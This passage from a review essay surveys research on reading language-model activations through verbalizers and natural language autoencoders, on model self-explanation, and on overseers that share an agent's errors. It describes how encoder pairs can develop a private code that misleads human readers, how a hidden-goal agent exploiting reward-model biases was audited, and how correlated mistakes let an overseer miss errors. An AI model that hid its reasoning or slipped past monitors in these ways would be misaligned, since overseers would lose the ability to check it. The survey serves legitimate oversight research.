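This is real progress on the first of Li and colleagues' controls, in which the agent has learned something the verbalizer hasn't, but the main experiments don't cover the reverse. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that their verbalizers often make wrong guesses because they were never trained to express uncertainty. A reader who gets an answer about every person can't tell which 14% are right.

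### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Another possible repair is to reduce a verbalizer's reward when its description leaves out what is in the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this with two copies of the agent. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text. The other copy, the *reconstructor*, is given only that text and tries to reconstruct h. The closer the reconstruction ĥ is to h, the higher the verbalizer's reward. No one has to write questions or know the answers for this training.

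They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The two networks first practise on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the score to 0.3–0.4. Further training raises it to 0.6–0.8 for the three Claude models in the study.

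The descriptions have given researchers hypotheses they could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one such case, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the first obvious clue in the prompt, the word "vodka". This suggested that the model had learned to guess users' native languages, and the researchers found training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

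They also tested descriptions by editing them. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two reconstructions to the agent's activation. About half the time, the poem changed to fit the mouse. In another case, they changed a description so that even numbers led to a penalty instead of a reward, and the agent gave more odd numbers.

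Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that such edits show a causal link, but not that the description names the right cause. The edit about penalties might have changed a belief about rewards, or it might have acted like a new instruction in the prompt. They also criticise Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) for presenting the method to the public as turning Claude's "thoughts" into text, because readers may then treat a description as testimony.

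Li and colleagues' objection applies most strongly to the most impressive result. The agent was a version of Haiku 3.5 whose training included documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Its hidden goal was to exploit those biases. Descriptions of its activations sometimes mentioned the Oxford study, and they helped an automated auditor find the cause of its behaviour. But the verbalizer began as a copy of this agent, so it had learned from the same documents.

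The activations did have some effect on the explanations, because those from autoencoders for a later layer never mentioned reward models. But the details could still have come from the verbalizer's own memory. An experimenter could test this by giving the same verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and checking whether its explanations still mentioned the study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report such a test, though they acknowledge that a verbalizer could infer more than an activation contains.

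A verbalizer trained for one model can also be used on an agent made by modifying that model, so that the agent has knowledge the verbalizer lacks. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this on agents hiding a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from the agent's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. It recovered the word for most agents. Natural language autoencoders can therefore pass a version of the first control, but like Activation Oracles, they still need to be tested on the reverse one.

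### Good reconstructions of false descriptions

A description can be good enough to rebuild an activation and still be false, so no reconstruction score can guarantee what a reader will learn. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves this with a simple argument. Suppose a verbalizer always writes "victim" for rubble and "rubble" for a victim, and the reconstructor swaps the words back before rebuilding the activation. The reconstructions are as good as they would be without the swaps, but anyone who reads the descriptions in plain English is misled.

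*How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares autoencoders that start from reasonable guesses about a text with ones that start from deliberately bad guesses, such as that a baking recipe is about dogs. According to Denamganaï's summary, the autoencoders that started from bad guesses reconstructed activations nearly as well, but about a tenth as many of their claims were plausible.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that, in ordinary use, the verbalizer's descriptions usually got the theme of a text right but often made false claims about specifics. For a passage about Korean royal history, for instance, the verbalizer cited a source that the passage never mentioned. On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The researchers advise reading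 the descriptions for themes, especially ones that recur from token to token.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested 1,517 specific claims in an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations. The descriptions had a reconstruction score of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but replacing a claim with a false alternative noticeably lowered the score for only about 2% of the claims. The true share is probably higher, because the score isn't very sensitive. A related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

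Dingeto also found that specific facts were much harder to recover from these activations with a probe than the general topic was. If many of the details are missing from the activation, the verbalizer must be supplying them, probably from what texts of that kind usually contain. That would again be projection, but only in the parts of the description that have little effect on the reward.

The two networks can also develop a private code, in which the verbalizer uses false wording that its own reconstructor has learned to interpret. This happened in all five runs with standard training on artificial tasks where Dingeto knew exactly what each activation contained, and a separately trained reconstructor couldn't use the wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this in the Claude autoencoders, where paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered scores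 only slightly.

Denamganaï measured what these problems mean for a reader. A language model acting as judge read the description of an activation and had to pick the true account of the underlying conversation from several. The result is a gain over the same judge with shuffled evidence:

gain = (score − score with shuffled evidence) / (perfect score − score with shuffled evidence)

When the false accounts differed from the true one in only one or two claims, the gain was 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 92–100% when judges had the transcript of the conversation instead. Judges were much better at using a description to tell which of several different conversations it belonged to. The descriptions therefore identify an activation well, as the reward requires, but give judges little help in rejecting a false account that resembles the true one.

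### Repairs that reduce false details

Several groups have since tried to reduce these errors. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that ordinary autoencoder training made descriptions more useful for predicting the agent's behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, by contrast, had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. Chen's alternative method scores a description by how well it fits the whole range of activations it could refer to, instead of a single reconstruction. This method kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

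Dingeto trains the agent instead of the verbalizer. Extra predictors, trained alongside the agent, push it to store chosen facts in a form that a linear probe can read. In the artificial tasks, new verbalizers stated those facts correctly almost every time. In a small real language model, Pythia-160M, they were correct only 44–46% of the time, but the probe could separate their true claims from their false ones. The probe provides a check that doesn't depend on the verbalizer's knowledge, but only for facts that someone chose in advance, and only if the developer is willing to alter the agent.

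*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, September 2026) presents a method that separates reading an activation from answering questions. One model reconstructs the agent's input text from a single activation, without seeing any question. A second model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone. Training favours reconstructions that preserve the original's gist, details, names and numbers.

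Zhao and colleagues compared it with earlier verbalizers, including the *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which can read activations from several different models. These are the results for activations from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Gist questions | Detail questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation Oracle | 38% | 47% |
| Latent interpretation tuning | 42% | 53% |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | 45% | 53% |
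| New method, Llama as reader | 59% | 62% |
| New method, Qwen3-4B as reader | 63% | 62% |

The new method's best scores are higher than those of the strongest earlier method by 17.1 percentage points on gist and 9.3 points on details. In tests with clinical summaries, it also invented patients' names far less often. However, the final stage of training made the reconstructions more repetitive. With Qwen3-4B as the reader, the share of reconstructions in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from under 2% to 37%.

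These scores compare answers with the source text, so they measure how well the method recovers the agent's input. Li and colleagues' text-only baseline already has that input. In PersonaQA, a perfect reconstruction would be "My name is Gravos Brixuna", which doesn't mention Veloria, even though the agent had learned to link the two. The method would therefore fail the first control by design. It should do better on the reverse control, because a reader could see that the reconstruction contained only a name, so any country in the answer must have come from the second model.

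Some questions about an agent can't be answered from its input alone. For example, a perfect copy of a prompt would include any hint it contained, but a reader still couldn't tell whether the agent had used the hint. Denamganaï gave agents multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then ran them again without it to see whether it had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect from the activations whether it had. The autoencoders' descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them could tell little about its effect. Activation Oracles did little better.

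## Whether a model explains itself better than another model can

A verbalizer's explanation is wrong when it fills gaps in an activation with its own knowledge, as in the PersonaQA tests. If an agent explained itself, there would be no second model whose knowledge could be mistaken for the agent's. The agent might also have *privileged access* to information that outsiders can't get from its inputs and outputs. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this with hunger, which you can notice in yourself without observing your own behaviour.

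A correct self-report doesn't prove such access. According to the same paper, a language model that has just written a sentence can state its own temperature, or randomness setting, but a different model can infer the setting just as well from the prompt and the sentence. When the prompt asks for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reports a high temperature whatever the real setting is.

### Two explainers, one set of facts

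The standard test compares two explainers of the same agent. Researchers record how model A behaves, train A to predict that behaviour, and train model B on the same records of A. Both then answer questions about new cases:

self-advantage = accuracy of A about A − accuracy of B about A

Since both learned from the same evidence, a positive difference should come from something A has that B lacks. But B might be a worse learner, so a careful test repeats the comparison with B as the agent.

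Binder and colleagues found that models predicted their own behaviour in hypothetical scenarios better than other models did, and attributed this advantage to privileged access. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objection by Song and colleagues, who argue that a model predicts any similar model well and is most similar to itself. They found no advantage beyond what similarity would explain.

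A self-explainer can also score well by projection, since what it would do itself rarely differs from what the agent does.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, still lists privileged access as a hypothesis. Three studies from the past year or so reach different conclusions about it.

### Features, activations and hints

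Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained explainers on three kinds of question, using experiments on the target model to supply the answers:

- What does a feature represent? A feature is a direction in the model's activations, such as one that responds to names of cities.
- How does the output change if an activation from another sentence replaces the original? With an activation from "Rome is the capital of", a model completing "Paris is the capital of" might answer Italy.
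- How does the answer to a multiple-choice question change without the hint in the prompt?

For the questions about features, each explainer received a feature of the target model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a list of numbers and described it in words. The researchers then tested the explainers on whole activations, which were not in their training data. Both scores are out of 100, and the second measures how well a description predicts where the model's activations will match the one described.

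| Explainer | Match with reference description of a feature | Prediction from description of a whole activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with alignment | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without alignment | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Copying the description of the nearest known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

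The target explained itself better than a much larger model explained it, but Llama 3 8B, an earlier release, did as well as the target. This fits Song's objection, because a closely related model would have no access to the target's states beyond the numbers every explainer received. Li and colleagues also found that explainers did better the more their activations resembled the target's.

The larger model was at a disadvantage partly because its activations are longer lists of numbers than the target's. Fitting a mapping between the two models' activations in advance ("with alignment") nearly tripled the larger model's score on whole activations.

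For the other two kinds of question, the target was Qwen3 8B. It exactly predicted the result of replacing an activation 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. For removing a hint, Qwen was exactly right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Both explainers saw only text on the hint questions, so format can't explain the 25-point gap. But Qwen could predict what it would answer without the hint by just answering the question, which is the helpful kind of projection. It still had to learn to do this, since it was exactly right only 8.9% of the time before training.

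### Swapping one model's reasons for another's

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models without training them to explain anything. Each model made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and gave its reasons. Five other language models then predicted its decision on a similar case, in which at most two details were different. They did this once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

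gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision:

| Family | Gain with the model's own explanation | Gain with another family's | Difference in points (95% interval) |
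| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 (3.5 to 5.0) |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 (2.1 to 3.8) |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 (1.8 to 3.6) |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 (1.6 to 2.9) |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 (0.9 to 2.6) |

A model's own explanations have a small but consistent advantage over those from other models. The other models were explaining their own decisions and knew nothing about the target, so presenting their reasons as the target's is projection by design. These replacement explanations still provided 88–95% of the benefit, so most of what made the explanations useful was common to all the models.

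Mayne and colleagues attribute the remainder to privileged self-knowledge. Some of it may come from the reasoning that most of these models write before answering, though the Gemma models, which write none, also showed an advantage. The researchers also varied whether the explanation came before or after the decision. An explanation that comes first can shape the decision, which would help predict it without any introspection.

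Even self-explanations misled all five predictors about 6–9% of the time for the leading models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve into the men.

### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for causes that nobody had planted. They ran models on prompts taken mostly from real conversations. Another language model, typically Claude Opus 4.6, then picked out unexpected behaviour and tested possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread the line of code "randomNum(10, 2)" in 26 of 30 responses, saying it gives numbers from 2 to 9 when it gives 2 to 11. When the investigating model renamed the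 code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 responses.

Each experiment becomes a claim that a specific edit would change the behaviour. The claim counts as true if the edit moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it moved the rate by 15 or less. False claims are hard to spot because the investigator thought they were worth testing.

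The researchers then trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 23,944 claims about themselves, and trained a separate copy of each on the same number of claims about the other model. On over 1,300 new claims about each target model, the other model trained on the target's behaviour did as well as the target trained on its own. All four trained models came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no such training and saw only the conversation.

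### What could reconcile the results

Li and colleagues used essentially the same pair of models for their hint test, so the choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement. The kind of question might explain it. A model computes a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question in a single pass through its network, but no single pass computes how often a mistake appears in 30 long responses to an edited prompt.

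Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, make a similar argument about general tendencies. They asked models from six companies to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer in a given subject when a user objected. Even when a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions correlated at only 0.24 with its measured behaviour. Asking it about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well (0.28). The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better (0.35), though averaging also removes noise. In a fairer comparison of individual models, predictions correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour.

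A model's description of itself may describe AI assistants in general. Frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did not estimate their own tendencies detectably more accurately than smaller models did. When a high rate of a behavior was harmful, models also gave lower estimates for themselves than for AI agents in general.

An average could also hide a real self-advantage. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether its answer to a question would be right. Activations from a different model generally worked about as well. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On the remaining factual questions, a model's own activations predicted better in all nine comparisons, by about 5%, but they gave no advantage in mathematics.

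These disagreement cases put the outside classifier at a disadvantage, because anything it has learned about the other model's success now favours the wrong prediction. However, the same disadvantage was present in mathematics, where no gap appeared, so the selection of cases alone probably doesn't explain the result. Karvonen and colleagues scored all their claims together, but they could separately analyse the edits that change Qwen's behaviour and not Llama's.

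Access to activations is a weaker explanation for why a model might explain itself better than another model can. Qwen recomputes its own activations whenever it rereads its conversation, but this gave it no advantage over Llama. Karvonen and colleagues also let Opus 4.8 use Activation Oracles and natural language autoencoders on Gemma's activations, but this did not improve its predictions.

The training data is the remaining possible explanation. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that with such varied behaviour, both models may still have been learning the target's general habits, and that an advantage would appear only later. Li and colleagues found the reverse for features, where the self-explainer's lead was greatest early on. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama, the self-explainer, reached 71–89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached only 24–66%. Repeating the comparison of claims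 with several amounts of training data would show which pattern it follows.

### An agent that has no words

The medic's policy and a chess network can't explain themselves because they have no language ability to train. Explainers do better when they are similar to the model they explain. That finding might carry over to these networks, but it comes only from language models, and it isn't encouraging. Qwen3 8B described Llama 3.1 8B's whole activations worse than a method that copied the nearest known description, even though Qwen and Llama are both language models of about the same size. A language model presumably has even less in common with a network that turns a map of rooms into a move. A good mapping between the two might help, as it did for the larger Llama, but none of these studies tested one on a specialist policy.

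A developer could instead train a language model to imitate the medic and then have it explain itself. Its explanation might follow its own current behaviour, as a result in *Introspective Coupling* suggests. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to say how its answers would change without a hint, using correct explanations of its earlier behaviour as labels. They held its behaviour roughly steady during training, but it still drifted a little. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, although it was never trained on labels for that behaviour.

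Qwen still described itself better than it described Llama 3.1 8B when all the explanations in training were about Llama, whose correct explanations agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time. This is encouraging for self-explanation, but it suggests that an overseer trained on another agent's reasons may give its own instead. The test of this is indirect, because the questions were about Qwen's own answers. If the same thing happened with the imitator, its explanations would follow its own policy, making it another surrogate that is right about the medic only where the imitation is accurate.

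### What a similar overseer would miss

An overseer can understand an agent without catching its mistakes. The parcel agent took route B because it had learned too low a value for route A. An overseer that had learned the same wrong value would give the agent's real reason for choosing B, but would also agree with the choice.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models share mistakes. Their measure starts from a simpler one:

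overlap = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy agree on 82% of questions by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree on 91%, the overlap is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. The full version also takes account of which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly.

Goel and colleagues had nine language models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers corrected for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged the small Qwen2.5 7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B to be right 67% of the time, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Among 130 models, the more capable ones also had more mistakes in common.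 These are correlations on multiple-choice tests, and the researchers note that they don't establish cause.

Later work has found the same overlap in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

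Even a modest correlation between an agent's errors and an overseer's makes the overseer less likely to catch the agent's mistakes. Suppose each misjudges 10% of true-or-false claims. If their errors are independent, the overseer misses 10% of the agent's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, which *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports for the answers of 15 open models, the overseer misses about a third. Classifiers that read the overseers' activations reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims, but only because they were more accurate. The classifiers' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers.

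A developer could use one overseer that resembles the agent to explain it and a different one to check it. But an overseer from another family may not make different mistakes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated quantities, and pairs from the same family did not make detectably more similar errors than other pairs. The developer would have to measure directly how much the two overseers' errors overlap. This usually requires questions with known answers, which are missing where oversight matters most.
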